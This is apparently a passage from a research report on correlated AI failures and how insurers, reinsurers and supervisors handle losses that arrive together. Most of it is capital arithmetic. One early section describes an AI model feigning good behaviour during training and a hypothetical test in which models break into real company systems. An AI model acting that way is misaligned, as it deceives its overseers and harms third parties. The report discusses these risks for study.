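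The results cover yes-or-no classification, which is much simpler than writing a contract, and the effect of a shared pretrained model still needs study. But the results suggest why a new developer may add little diversity. If two companies train on nearly the same public text, anything missing from that text can leave a gap in both their models.

### Safety methods and tests in common

Developers may also rely on the same alignment techniques, which are methods for making an AI system behave as its makers intend. Many developers now combine several techniques so that if one fails, another may still work. This helps much less if the techniques fail together.

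Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine seven techniques and ask which of seven conditions could defeat each of them. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training rewards the better ones.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another AI system does the rating.
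- Weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.

All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. AI capabilities might become extreme or advance in sudden jumps. A model might learn early in training to feign good behaviour. Tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, might cause bad behaviour in many other areas. Judging an answer might be no easier than producing it. And a model might apply the wrong lesson from its training to new situations, a danger that Dung and Mai find in six of the seven techniques.

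Other combinations of safety techniques share fewer weaknesses. In AI debate, two systems argue before a human judge. In representation engineering, developers alter the internal activity that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. According to Dung and Mai, debate can expose a model that feigns good behaviour, which representation engineering might miss, while representation engineering works under several conditions that could make debate fail. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

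Dung and Mai describe their argument about how the techniques might fail as exploratory. They give no probabilities, and two techniques with the same weakness need not fail on the same occasion. Some of the judgements are also unsettled. Dung and Mai warn in the text that iterated amplification, in which a person divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems, may be open to deception and collusion, but in the summary table they mark it as open to neither. An insurer could use the analysis to decide what to ask developers about their safeguards, but not to set a correlation between failures.

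Shared testing practices can make models look more alike than they are. Suppose three developers each test whether their model can break into computer systems, and each tells the model that the targets are simulated. One test in ten is connected to the internet by mistake, and in those tests the model breaks into a real company's systems half the time. If the developers make this mistake independently, the chance that all three models break into real systems is 1 in 8,000. If they share a set-up, so that the mistake affects all three tests or none, the chance is 1 in 80, which is a hundred times higher even though the models are the same.

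The shared set-up would explain why all three models had the opportunity at the same time, but not why each so often went ahead. To find out whether the models share a weakness, a tester could run all three through many sealed trials that vary the signs that the targets are real. If the models went ahead in the same trials more often than expected from their separate rates, they would probably be misreading the same signs, and correcting the test set-up would not remove that correlation once the models were in use.

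## How insurers handle AI losses that arrive together

Insurers already sell policies that cover AI losses, so they have to set prices before researchers settle how often AI models fail together. The right price for each policy depends on how many customers could claim in the same year.

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each paying up to 5 million dollars a year for losses from the customer's AI system. Each customer has a 1 per cent chance of a full claim each year, independently of the others. The insurer expects ten claims a year, costing 50 million dollars, and in 99.5 per cent of years it gets no more than 19. To cover claims in those years, it needs about 45 million dollars of capital beyond the expected claims. If investors want 10 per cent a year on that capital, the insurer can charge about 54,500 dollars per policy, before its own expenses.

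Now suppose 400 of the customers use the same foundation model, and each year there is also a 1 per cent chance of a fault that gives all 400 a full claim. Expected claims rise by only 40 per cent, to 70 million dollars. But a year with the fault costs about 2 billion dollars, so the insurer needs almost that much capital, and the price of a policy rises to about 266,000 dollars. Nearly three quarters of that price pays for capital that the insurer barely uses in 99 years out of 100. Insurers call it accumulation when policies build up that could all face claims from one event.

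### Limits, exclusions and caps

The simplest response is to lower the limit. If the insurer halves its limit to 2.5 million dollars, the shared fault costs it 1 billion instead of 2 billion. But ordinary claims halve as well, so each dollar of cover costs the same as before. A lower limit makes the loss small enough for the insurer to survive, but does not make the policies more independent.

Policies can have a limit for each event and an aggregate limit for the whole year. Both matter when a customer's model repeats one mistake, because 2,000 bad decisions might otherwise count as 2,000 events with a limit each. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that insurers specify which shared features turn many claims into one event. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which offers AI insurance and certifies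 AI agents against its own standard. Neither limit restricts how many customers can claim at once.

Policy terms that remove small claims do little to reduce an insurer's losses from a large event. In the earlier example of 100 firms that depend on one provider, a 12-hour waiting period would remove every claim from the two-hour and eight-hour outages, but only 14 per cent of the cost of the two-day outage.

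An insurer could also cap its total payout to all customers after one provider's failure. With a cap of 500 million dollars, the 400 customers in the example would each get a quarter of their claim. The insurer would know its worst loss in advance, but customers wouldn't know how much of their claims would be paid until the failure happened.

An exclusion for failures of the model provider goes further, bringing the price back to about 54,500 dollars and leaving the 400 customers to bear the 2 billion dollars themselves. Trout and colleagues recommend such exclusions for now, but warn that insurers can't enforce them without good technical logs. A wrong answer may come from the model, the customer's instructions or a document the customer supplied, and someone has to prove which. The policies diversify well only because they no longer cover the losses that arrive together, so any diversification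 credit for them depends on courts upholding the exclusion.

A cap on exposure to any one AI provider leaves the cover intact but limits who can buy it. Trout and colleagues put the combined share of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at over 80 per cent of deployments. If an insurer's customers match that market, at least one of the three must serve more than a quarter of them. An insurer that capped each provider at a fifth of its customers would then have to turn some away. It would also have to know which models its customers use, and Trout and colleagues find that nobody systematically tracks this.

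Some events affect users of every model. Three cloud companies supply about 60 per cent of the computing that AI agents run on. A single court ruling that widened liability could increase claims against all kinds of AI users, even if an insurer had spread its policies across providers. According to Trout and colleagues, unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring parts of the liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

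| Insurer's choice | Cost to the insurer of the shared fault | Who bears the difference |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 billion dollars | – |
| Halve the limit | 1 billion | Customers |
| Accept at most 200 customers per model | 1 billion | Other insurers or uninsured firms |
| Cap the total for one provider's failure | 500 million | Customers |
| Buy reinsurance above 500 million | 500 million | Reinsurers |
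| Exclude provider failures | 0 | Customers |

To choose among these, the insurer needs an estimate of the loss. In a disaster scenario, analysts assume a specific event, such as a three-day failure of the largest provider, and work out which policies would pay and how much. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have done this for cyberattacks. Trout and colleagues want AI scenarios that include the probable maximum loss, the loss to expect once in 100 or 250 years, and the capital an insurer would use up. The analysts don't need a correlation coefficient for a scenario, but they still have to judge how many customers the event would affect.

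### What insurers cover and exclude in 2026

Trout and colleagues estimate that in March 2026 over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent" cover, meaning it was in policies that don't mention AI. Insurers haven't charged specifically for this risk and can't easily count it. Chubb's *Risk Management* describes AI as a multiplier of existing risks in cyber, crime, directors' liability and general liability insurance. One faulty model could therefore lead to claims in several lines of business that an insurer treats as separate.

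Cyber insurance had the same problem. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, insurers found cyber losses in policies written for other purposes. Leung and colleagues recount that Lloyd's then gave insurers until 2020 to state in their property policies whether they covered cyber losses.

Some insurers are now excluding AI losses. Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies on 1 January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has filed a much broader exclusion, which Leung and colleagues judge to apply to 39 of the 55 AI threats they studied. Cueto cites a Reuters report from August that QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI instead of adding exclusions.

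A smaller group sells cover specifically for AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered a product that backs a seller's guarantee of how well its AI will perform. The company limits the payment under each guarantee, charges by volume and collects regular reports, which could reveal a cluster of failures early. Armilla launched its AI liability policy in April 2025 and raised the limit to 25 million dollars in January 2026, while AIUC advertises 50 million. Armilla and AIUC are agents that write policies using insurers' capital. Chaucer, for example, backs both Armilla's policy and a separate product for hallucinations, so a buyer or reinsurer could mistake them for independent sources of cover.

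Leung and colleagues compared the 55 threats with 26 products and exclusions. Where an insurer had taken a visible position, it said it covered the threat in 53 per cent of cases and excluded it in 20 per cent, and the rest were unclear. These figures come largely from marketing material, and Leung and colleagues expect the actual contracts to show much less cover. None of the products covered the accumulation of losses across many insurers.

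Insurers have little claims experience to support any of this. In a companion study of 3,054 public AI incidents, Leung and colleagues found none caused by model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes. Seven insurance products cover model drift, while only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

### Whether a model failure is like a storm

Leung and colleagues argue that dependence on a few foundation models is a new kind of insurance problem. Insurers already cope with hurricanes, which also cause thousands of claims at once. But a hurricane comes from outside the insured businesses, and its severity roughly follows something measurable, such as wind speed. A model failure can start with an ordinary update and has no obvious scale of severity.

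They apply six traditional tests of whether private insurers can cover a risk. Hallucinations pass all six, in their view. The failure of a shared model passes two:

- The loss happens by chance, so it passes.
- Insurers can estimate the probability only partly, from providers' records of past incidents.
- Losses are not independent, because every user faces the conditions for a claim together.
- The maximum loss has no clear bound as the number of users grows.
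- The premium needed would be more than customers would pay.
- Customers can't cause the failure deliberately, so it largely passes.

The example of 1,000 policies supports the point about price. If the insurer charged the cost of the shared fault only to the 400 customers exposed to it, each would pay about $580,000 for cover with an expected cost of about $100,000. The point about the maximum loss is weaker, because an insurer can never owe more than the sum of its policy limits, even though damage to the economy may have no clear bound. The insurer can choose that sum, but it may not be able to hold enough capital for it at a price customers accept.

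Leung and colleagues build on an argument by Kevin Kalinich of Aon, an insurance broker. Kalinich holds that insurers can absorb a very large loss at one customer but can't easily price an AI provider's mistake that affects many customers. Asia Insurance Review reports a similar warning from Armilla and the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, which consider loss histories and other usual tools unreliable for systemic AI risk. All three companies earn money from customers who want protection against such risks. The arithmetic of accumulation is sound regardless, but the companies' financial interest is a reason to ask for evidence when they describe the danger as large or unprecedented.

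Cyber insurance is the best test of whether the problem is new. Like AI failures, cyberattacks have no physical measure such as wind speed, and a weakness in common software can affect thousands of firms in many countries. Yet insurers have modelled failures of the large cloud companies for years, and Leung and colleagues acknowledge that cyber policies have expanded over time to cover new kinds of attack rather than exclude them. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the faulty security update of 2024 cost the United States tens of billions of dollars, and insurers still sell cyber cover. That is some evidence that insurers can cope with shared software failures, though we can't tell from the total economic loss how much they paid.

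AI risk differs most from cyber risk in errors of judgement that surface slowly. Cyber insurers' experience of outages helps predict losses when an AI provider's servers fail, but it is much less useful for predicting losses from these errors.

### The case that accumulation is manageable for now

Trout and colleagues take a milder view, although they also call the dominance of three providers a textbook condition for extreme losses. They note that each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and that most companies that build AI products keep a second provider ready. So far, only researchers have demonstrated attacks that might work on every model, and none of these demonstrations caused a major loss.

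Trout and colleagues add that developers rebuild much of the technology every few months, so a hidden fault has less time to cause losses than a toxic material used for decades. From 2023 to 2025, reported incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew by about 350 per cent a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent over the period. They caution that the data, which AIUC analysed, are too noisy for strong conclusions.

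These arguments work better for some losses than for others. A second provider keeps a business running during an outage, but nobody switches to it when the first model gives a wrong answer that looks right. A new version can fix a fault, but the claims for advice the old version gave remain. The fall in incidents per use shows that failures have become less frequent on average, not that they coincide less often. A rare shared fault would probably not appear in a three-year record.

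Insurers can currently manage AI losses that arrive together largely because they have kept their commitments small. Trout and colleagues call exclusions and limits in the tens of millions of dollars blunt but effective. However, they want insurers to move beyond these measures, and believe large companies could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030. A fault that led 1,000 customers to claim their full limits would cost insurers $25 billion if each limit were $25 million, and $1 trillion if each were $1 billion.

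Trout and colleagues expect the danger of AI losses arriving together to grow as AI agents handle more money and deal more with one another. Agents from different companies could together cause failures that none of them would have caused alone, and the paper guesses that no more than fifty people worldwide study such failures full-time. The risk from any one provider could rise if developers settle on a favourite, or fall if they spread their work across several.

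The two papers differ little in practice. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding provider failures for now, and Leung and colleagues predict that insurers will do so. Kalinich is one of the many contributors to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, though contributors did not have to endorse all of it. The papers differ mostly on how far better data and standards could let insurers remove the exclusions later.

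### The four zones in the Zurich and St.Gallen study

*The AI Resilience Challenge*, a joint study by Zurich and the University of St.Gallen published on 23 November 2026, distinguishes concentration (a shared provider) from correlation (shared weaknesses). A cap on each provider may not be enough, because two customers of different providers would count separately towards the caps even if their models shared a weakness and made the same mistake.

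As Cueto describes them, the study's four risk zones depend on how well insurers understand a risk and how widely its losses could spread:

1. Limited losses that insurers understand and that existing products can in principle cover.
2. Losses with an identifiable cause that can affect many companies at once.
3. Errors that are hard to understand, where it is unclear who is liable or how the AI reached its decision.
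4. Systemic losses whose causes and scale are almost impossible to determine in advance.

Ordinary pooling should work in the first zone. A provider's outage belongs in the second, where an insurer can count the exposed customers and write a scenario. In the third, the insurer may not know whether two claims have the same cause, so it can't tell whether its exposure is growing. A risk can move between zones as more firms adopt AI or get better at recovering from failures, so a capital figure that was right last year may now be wrong.

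The zones can't be used to calculate that figure. Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) notes that they are conceptual and have no failure probabilities attached. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) adds that the study did not measure how often systemic failures happen or what they cost. Since 36 of the study's 50 interviews were with Zurich executives, the study is mainly evidence of what experienced people at one insurer worry about.

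The study lists rising premiums, lower limits, more exclusions and stricter documentation requirements as possible early signs that AI risk is becoming unmanageable. Some are already visible, but insurers control all four and may also tighten terms simply to protect profits. The study also suggests that especially large losses may need public-private schemes like those for terrorism and natural disasters. Zurich would benefit if such a scheme took over losses that the insurer would otherwise have to pay or exclude.

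### Passing the largest losses to others

An insurer can buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. In the example, a reinsurer might pay 1.5 billion dollars of the 2 billion loss. This works well if the reinsurer's other business covers unrelated risks, such as earthquakes in Japan. But if it sells the same protection to ten insurers whose customers use the same model, one fault in that model costs it 15 billion dollars. Leung and colleagues think reinsurers must either cover model failure as a separate risk with its own total limit, or exclude it from ordinary contracts and sell that cover separately.

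Firms in one industry could also form their own insurer, which would pay ordinary claims from a common fund and buy protection against larger ones. Leung and colleagues find this most plausible where the members use AI in similar ways. Fair premiums are easier to set for similar members, but those members are also more likely to suffer the same fault, so the fund would depend heavily on the protection it bought.

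Catastrophe bonds raise money from investors, who earn interest but lose some or all of their investment if a stated event happens. For AI, the event might be an outage or the suspension of a model. Leung and colleagues explain that no market for AI catastrophe bonds exists because nobody has agreed on a trigger that closely follows insured losses. A bond that paid out when a model was unavailable for two weeks would have paid after the US government's order against Fable 5, although few businesses can have depended on a three-day-old model. It would pay nothing if a model stayed available but misread leases for years. Investors like hurricane bonds partly because storms have little to do with share prices, which is probably not true of a disaster at a leading AI company.

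Governments can cover losses too large for any of these arrangements, because they can borrow and spread the cost over many years. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide limited cover for AI catastrophes below about 50 billion dollars and almost none above that. They estimate American losses from the attacks of 11 September 2001 at roughly 150 billion dollars in today's money. After the attacks, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which halted large building projects and grounded airlines until the government stepped in.

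A similar backstop for AI would need an official decision that a qualifying event had happened and a threshold of insured losses above which the government would pay. Leung and colleagues rank it highest of the options for capacity but also for moral hazard, since insurers and their customers have less reason to be careful when taxpayers bear the largest losses. They therefore want insurers to keep a substantial share of the losses. They expect a backstop to be the last option adopted, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments to act.

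Trout and colleagues suggest preparing sooner by combining a backstop with catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and a mutual insurer for the companies that develop the most advanced models. The mutual would follow the example of the nuclear industry, where operators accept inspections by their peers and pay lower premiums if they do well. Private insurers, including the firms that AIUC works with, would keep the smaller and more profitable layers, so the price they paid for the public guarantee would matter a good deal.

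A cheaper first step would use the existing American terrorism insurance programme. Each year the Federal Insurance Office asks participating insurers to estimate their losses from one specified attack. Trout and colleagues propose that the office choose an attack involving AI, which would make insurers add up their exposure to the same event before it happened.

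## Whether an AI diversification credit could pass a supervisor's tests

An insurer that keeps its AI losses, instead of excluding or reinsuring them, will want a diversification credit to make the capital affordable. To get one through its own capital model under Solvency II, it would have to meet the conditions of Article 234, which come down to three tests: identify what makes the risks move together, allow for extreme years, and justify the assumptions with data. The insurer might ask for credit because it covers many deployments of one AI model, because its customers use models from several developers, or because one AI model can cause several kinds of loss.

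### What the measured correlations would allow

The simplest approach is to put the measured correlations between models' errors into the square-root formula. For equal risks with a common correlation r, the credit can't exceed 1 − √r, however many deployments the insurer covers. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between separate runs of one model, which caps the credit near 18 per cent. With ten deployments, the credit would already be 16 per cent. After removing questions whose answers the models might have seen, Spiro found a correlation of 0.78 between different developers' models, which caps the credit near 12 per cent.

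These two figures would give an insurer less credit for using three developers than for using one, which makes little sense. The figures come from different tasks, and Spiro's includes the effect of a shared outcome. Begin and colleagues' comparison is fairer because it uses the same kind of questions throughout. The correlation fell from 0.68 to 0.40 when the models differed, which would raise the cap to 37 per cent.

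The correlation for a single model also varies, from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral, so the cap could be 23 or 9 per cent. When Begin and colleagues told ten copies of one model to play different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. At face value this would raise the cap from 23 to 34 per cent, although a fault in the weights would still affect every copy.

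All these correlations describe answers to the same question, but an insurer's customers mostly ask different ones. Suppose two customers ask the same question 5 per cent of the time and unrelated questions otherwise. The correlation between their errors is then 0.05 × 0.68, or about 0.03, and the cap on the credit rises to 82 per cent.

The true figure could also be much higher, because an insurer covers a whole year of decisions. Suppose each customer makes 10,000 decisions a year with the model, and the errors in any two decisions, at the same firm or at different firms, have a correlation of only 0.001. Each firm's unrelated mistakes largely average out over the year while the shared ones add up, so the correlation between two firms' annual totals is about 0.91. That caps the credit below 5 per cent. Neither calculation is much of a guide to extreme years. In the earlier example of 100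 deployments, the right credit was zero even though the correlation was only 0.10.

A wrong answer also does no harm until somebody acts on it. Spiro tested whether AI models had influenced human forecasts on 179 questions that were open on Metaculus both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. Human forecasts had moved towards the answers that the models later gave, but Spiro found no significant influence after allowing for people's general movement towards the truth. The test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated. Metaculus forecasts were much more accurate than the models', so the forecasters had little reason to copy them. Employees who know less than the model may be more likely to follow it.

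### Many deployments of one model

An insurer with many customers who use the same AI model can identify much of what they share, such as the model version, the provider's servers and the safety filters. This satisfies much of the first test, provided the insurer knows which customers use the model.

But the chance of a shared fault may depend on how many customers there are. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work for the US Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity, study groups of AI agents that run on one foundation model. They point out that a widely used model is an attractive target. If one weakness works against every user, an attacker's reward grows with the number of users, while the cost of the attack may stay the same. Adding deployments could then make the worst event more likely as well as larger.

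The claim fails the second test, because a fault that reaches every customer can account for nearly all of the loss in the worst years. Most faults may reach only a few customers, but the insurer would still need evidence about the worst ones, which records of single deployments won't provide. When Nagaraj and Lee raised the correlation between simulated agents from 0.55 to 0.80, the danger was in the total loss for the whole group, and no single session broke its loss limit.

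The third test is no easier, because an insurer would need about 600 model-years without a shared fault to show with 95 per cent confidence that one occurs less than once in 200 years. An insurer following ten models at once would need 60 years. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which analyses AI software subscriptions as a form of insurance, notes that there is too little history of AI catastrophes to estimate tail dependence directly. Its only suggestion is to use evidence from similar events, such as cloud outages, software supply-chain incidents and faulty model releases.

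Even good evidence would soon be out of date. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so actuarial models will always lag behind. Blier-Wong adds that a provider can change how much computation a model uses per answer without changing the version name. An insurer might then rely on tests of a service that its customers no longer receive.

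### Several developers' models

Spreading customers over several developers gives the insurer its strongest case for a diversification credit, because some large losses affect only one developer's customers. The US government's order against Fable 5, for example, did not apply to other developers' models.

Suppose the insurer covers 99 deployments, 33 on each of three developers' models. Each deployment has a 5 per cent chance of failing by itself, and each model has a separate 0.6 per cent chance of a fault that disables all its deployments. A year with two such faults is very rare, so the 99.5 per cent VaR is 37 and the credit is 63 per cent. Now add a single event that disables all three models:

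| Chance of an event that disables all three models | 99.5% VaR | Diversification credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37 | 63% |
| 0.4% | 39 | 61% |
| 0.6% | 99 | 0% |

Such an event might be an attack that works on every model, or a new kind of fraud that none of them detects. The insurer can't estimate its probability precisely enough to know which row applies. Expected shortfall would at least make the change between the last two rows less abrupt.

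This claim also has trouble with the first test, because researchers have not isolated what causes different developers' models to make some of the same mistakes. An insurer that doesn't know why two models fail together can't tell when the link might become stronger. An insurer that buys from two vendors may also be relying on a single model, since different vendors can sell the same one, as they do with Fable 5.

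Customers' systems may also affect one another. Nagaraj and Lee describe a group of agents that each respond to the average behaviour of the others. If each agent passes on half of that average, a shock's effect on the group doubles. Nagaraj and Lee also prove that agents with different models and unrelated shocks can still have a common risk if they all follow one another more closely when conditions are bad. Using more developers doesn't remove that risk.

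Blier-Wong outlines an experiment that could provide some of the missing evidence. It concerns insurers' own pricing and reserving models, but researchers could adapt it to the systems of insurers' customers. They would run the same cases through products built on one shared model and products built on separately trained models, then compare how often the errors coincide. Repeating the test after each firm has fine-tuned its copy of the shared model would show how much of the dependence remains. Researchers would still have to follow the products in use to learn how many of those errors lead to claims.

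### Different kinds of loss from one model

An insurer might also argue that outages, bad advice, data theft and discrimination are largely unrelated. Sometimes one prevents another, since a model can't give bad advice while it is offline. The claims may also arrive years apart.

A single attack could still cause several of these losses. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, an attack makes harmful actions more likely, makes recovery harder and widens the damage. Attacks affected 3 per cent of sessions but accounted for 98 per cent of the worst 1 per cent of sessions. Multiplying the separate averages for these three factors gives an expected loss of $838 per session, less than half the true average of $1,775. Nagaraj and Lee built this link into the simulation, so the result illustrates what a common cause can do but isn't evidence that real losses behave this way. The Fable 5 case, in which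 one security weakness led to both a withdrawal and blocked requests, is real evidence, though only one example.

This claim fails the third test most clearly. Insurers have hardly any data on how often the different kinds of loss coincide, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes the question of how to capture links between risks with so little historical data. An insurer could draw a diagram of possible causes, which would help with the first test, but any correlations it added would rest on expert judgement.

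### Four risks under five rules

The choice of rule matters a good deal when the evidence is too weak to determine the correlation. Suppose an insurer covers customers who all use the same model. Its stand-alone requirements are 40 million euros for outages, 60 million for bad advice, 50 million for data theft and 30 million for discrimination, which add up to 180 million. The table shows the requirement under five rules. The last column shows the requirement if the insurer splits each risk into two equal halves, for instance by customer size, and applies the same rule to all eight.

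| Rule | Requirement (million euros) | Credit | Requirement with eight risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 180 | 0% | 180 |
| Correlation of 0.25 | 121 | 33% | 106 |
| Correlation of 0.75 | 163 | 10% | 159 |
| Half-and-half rule, using 0.25 | 150 | 16% | 143 |
| Split between shared and local causes | 145 | 19% | 134 |

Plain addition assumes that all four risks have their worst year together, so the insurer can't argue about correlations or lower the total by dividing its risks into more categories. It could still try to lower the stand-alone figures, for example by arguing that a shared fault has a probability just below 0.5 per cent and so doesn't affect the VaR. Addition also gives the insurer no reason to make its risks less dependent on each other, and the total can be too low if failures compound.

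A correlation of 0.25 assumes that the four kinds of loss are only weakly linked, as Solvency II does for most pairs of modules. If one fault caused all four losses at their stand-alone size, the insurer would be 59 million short. This rule is also the easiest to exploit by relabelling, which cuts the requirement by another 14 million without changing any policies.

With a correlation of 0.75, the same event would leave the insurer only 17 million short, and it would gain little from relabelling. But the rule treats every pair of risks as closely linked. An insurer that moved half its customers to an unrelated model would get no more credit unless the supervisor agreed to a lower correlation, so it would probably focus on arguing for one.

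Basel's half-and-half rule treats half of the modelled credit as real without identifying which half. An insurer can still gain by making its model more optimistic. If it reduced the correlation in its model from 0.25 to zero, the requirement would fall from 150 to 136.

The last rule divides the losses by cause. Suppose the insurer has traced 60 per cent of each stand-alone requirement to the shared model. It adds those parts, which gives 108 million. It treats the remaining 40 per cent as independent and combines those parts with the square-root formula, which gives 37 million. It then adds the two figures to get 145 million, on the assumption that the worst shared losses and the worst local ones could come in the same year.

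Of the five rules, only this one rewards an insurer for reducing what its customers share. But, like an exclusion for provider failures, it depends on someone proving what caused each loss. If the cause of 25 of the 60 percentage points was doubtful and the insurer counted them as local, the requirement would fall to 123.

Basing the split on ordinary claims would be worse. In the example of 100 deployments, only 11 per cent of failures came from the shared shock. An insurer that used this percentage would hold about 20 units when it needed 100.

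### Correlation rules in published proposals

Nagaraj and Lee propose an explicit correlation rule for AI. Under this rule, a firm whose agents share a base model should treat the correlation between their failures as about 1, give itself "no diversification credit", and simply add up the agents' risks.

Their own results support a less strict rule. In their simulation, a single agent needed $2,245 of capital. Each agent needed $153 in a group of 256 independent agents, and $782 in a group of 256 that shared one model. Sharing a model therefore raised the capital needed, but the group still earned a credit of 65 per cent. That corresponds to an equivalent correlation of about 0.12, which is far below 1, although the parameters are illustrative and 0.12 isn't an estimate for real agents.

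Their main theorem also separates the two parts of the loss. Suppose a shared fault has a 0.4 per cent chance of occurring each year and causes every agent to lose 1 unit. The expected shortfall over the worst 0.5 per cent of years then can't fall below 0.8 units per agent, however many agents there are. The agents' separate losses, by contrast, average out completely. A rule that followed the theorem would charge the shared part in full and allow a credit for the rest, much like the split by cause.

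Nagaraj and Lee also doubt that capital is the right tool. A reserve can't bring back stolen data, and they see no defensible way to convert other harms into money. Instead of calculating the capital required, they would calculate how much human review, reversibility and prevention is needed. Their objection is weaker for an insurer, whose own losses are always financial, but it does apply to the people harmed.

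*The Innovation Tax* (2026) contains a formula for the correlation between two banks' AI-driven decisions. It starts with the ordinary correlation, caused by factors such as interest rates, and adds an amount proportional to the overlap between the banks' AI vendors. If the ordinary correlation is 0.2, the overlap is 0.6 and full overlap would add 0.5, the result is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. A supervisor could build a correlation matrix this way, but the formula is an assumption. It also adds nothing for two banks with entirely different vendors, although researchers have found shared errors between models from different developers.

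Other proposals don't use correlations between firms. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026) suggests scoring AI vendors by how far a compromise could spread through the banking system. If a vendor scored in the top tenth and served enough banks, every bank that depended heavily on it would need more capital for operational risk. A bank could avoid this requirement by keeping its dependence just below the level that counts as heavy.

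*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts the Basel buffers to AI developers. One of its three measures multiplies a model's effective training compute by its autonomy and its reach. For a high score, the buffer would be more testing, time and independent audits rather than money. None of the three measures includes a correlation between models.

In *AgentBank*, Xiang et al. (2026) study how much cash a bank for AI agents would need to meet withdrawals. They show that a conventional square-root law for pooled reserves underestimates this amount when the agents' demands are correlated. For very large pools, they derive a single-factor limit like the Basel formula for loans. These results concern simultaneous withdrawals, which might happen even if no model had failed.

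### A credit for separation that firms can prove

The case for a credit is strongest for small, frequent losses with local causes, such as badly written instructions or an out-of-date price list. An insurer with 1,000 customers might see dozens of these losses in a year, enough to check whether they cluster. As with backup systems, about 30 failures, none with a shared cause, would show that shared causes account for less than a tenth of such losses.

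A credit would also give firms a reason to separate their systems. In the four-risk example, the split by cause lowers the requirement by 35 million euros. If capital costs 10 per cent a year, the insurer saves 3.5 million euros a year and could pass part of that on as discounts to customers that keep a working fallback. Under plain addition, the insurer would get no credit for a customer's fallback, however well it worked.

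The customer would have to prove that the fallback worked, for example by switching off the main model for two days without warning and seeing whether the business carried on. By the same arithmetic, about 30 successful trials would show that the fallback fails less than one time in ten. At one trial a month, that would take two and a half years, and both models would probably have changed several times by then.

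The case against a credit is that no insurer has enough data to rule out a rare shared fault. If a supervisor wrongly allows the credit of 35 million, the insurer saves money every year until the shared fault happens, and then it can't pay its policyholders. The insurer also has more to gain from collecting evidence of independence than from looking for hidden links. But refusing the whole credit because of such a fault would ignore the local losses that the insurer can measure.

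A supervisor could treat the two parts differently. It would specify a serious fault in the model that most of the insurer's customers use, and the insurer would calculate the cost and hold that amount in full. Only local losses would earn a credit. Suppose the specified fault would account for 125 million of the 180 million, leaving 10, 15, 10 and 20 million for local causes. The square-root formula reduces the local losses to 29 million, so the total is 154 million, a credit of 15 per cent. If proven fallbacks cut the cost of the specified fault by 20 million, the requirement would fall by the same amount.

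Some further conditions would make this rule harder to exploit. Losses with an unclear cause would count as shared. After a major update, the credit for a fallback would lapse until the customer had tested the fallback again. The supervisor could also set a minimum for the shared part, as engineers do for β. With a minimum of 20 per cent, the four-risk insurer could never hold less than 110 million, however good its evidence. The 20 per cent figure would be a matter of judgement, as the engineers' minimum is.

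The result would still depend on the scenario. If the supervisor always specified the failure of the largest model, insurers that had relied on that model alone could cut their loss to about a third by dividing their customers evenly among the three leading developers. But they would then all depend on the same three developers in the same proportions.

### When every insurer diversifies in the same way

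Economists studied this problem in banking before it arose for AI. Wagner (2008), in *The homogenization of the financial system and financial crises*, observes that large banks became more alike as they expanded beyond their traditional business, and shows that their stability may fall even though each gains from diversification. Wagner (2010), in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, shows that diversification makes each institution less likely to fail but a systemic crisis more likely.

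Suppose two insurers cover the users of two unrelated AI models. Faults in each model cost its insured users between 0 and 100 million euros a year in total, with every amount equally likely, and each insurer can pay up to 95 million. If each insurer covers all the users of a different model, each fails in 5 per cent of years, and both fail in the same year only 0.25 per cent of the time.

If each insurer instead covers half the users of each model, both pay the average of the two losses. They fail only if that average is above 95 million, which happens in 0.5 per cent of years. Each insurer is a tenth as likely to fail as before, but the chance that both fail has doubled. If the losses are 99 and 92 million, for instance, both insurers fail, whereas only one would have failed under the first arrangement.

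A diversification credit makes joint failure much more likely. Because each insurer is now safer, a supervisor that accepts a 5 per cent chance of failure could let it hold 84 million instead of 95 million, a credit of 11 per cent. Each insurer would then fail as often as it did when it specialised, but both would always fail together, so the chance of losing both in one year would rise from 0.25 per cent to 5 per cent.

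| Arrangement | Funds per insurer (million euros) | Chance that a given insurer fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each covers one model | 95 | 5% | 0.25% |
| Each covers half of both, no credit | 95 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Each covers half of both, with credit | 84 | 5% | 5% |

Whether the first arrangement is better than the second depends on how much extra harm a double failure does. If one insurer fails, its customers may be able to buy cover from the other, but if both fail, they may find none. In this example, the extra harm from a double failure would have to be more than 36 times the harm from a single failure for specialising to be better. The third arrangement has as many failures on average as the first, so any extra harm from double failures makes it worse for customers than the first. Its only gain is the 11 million of capital that each insurer saves.

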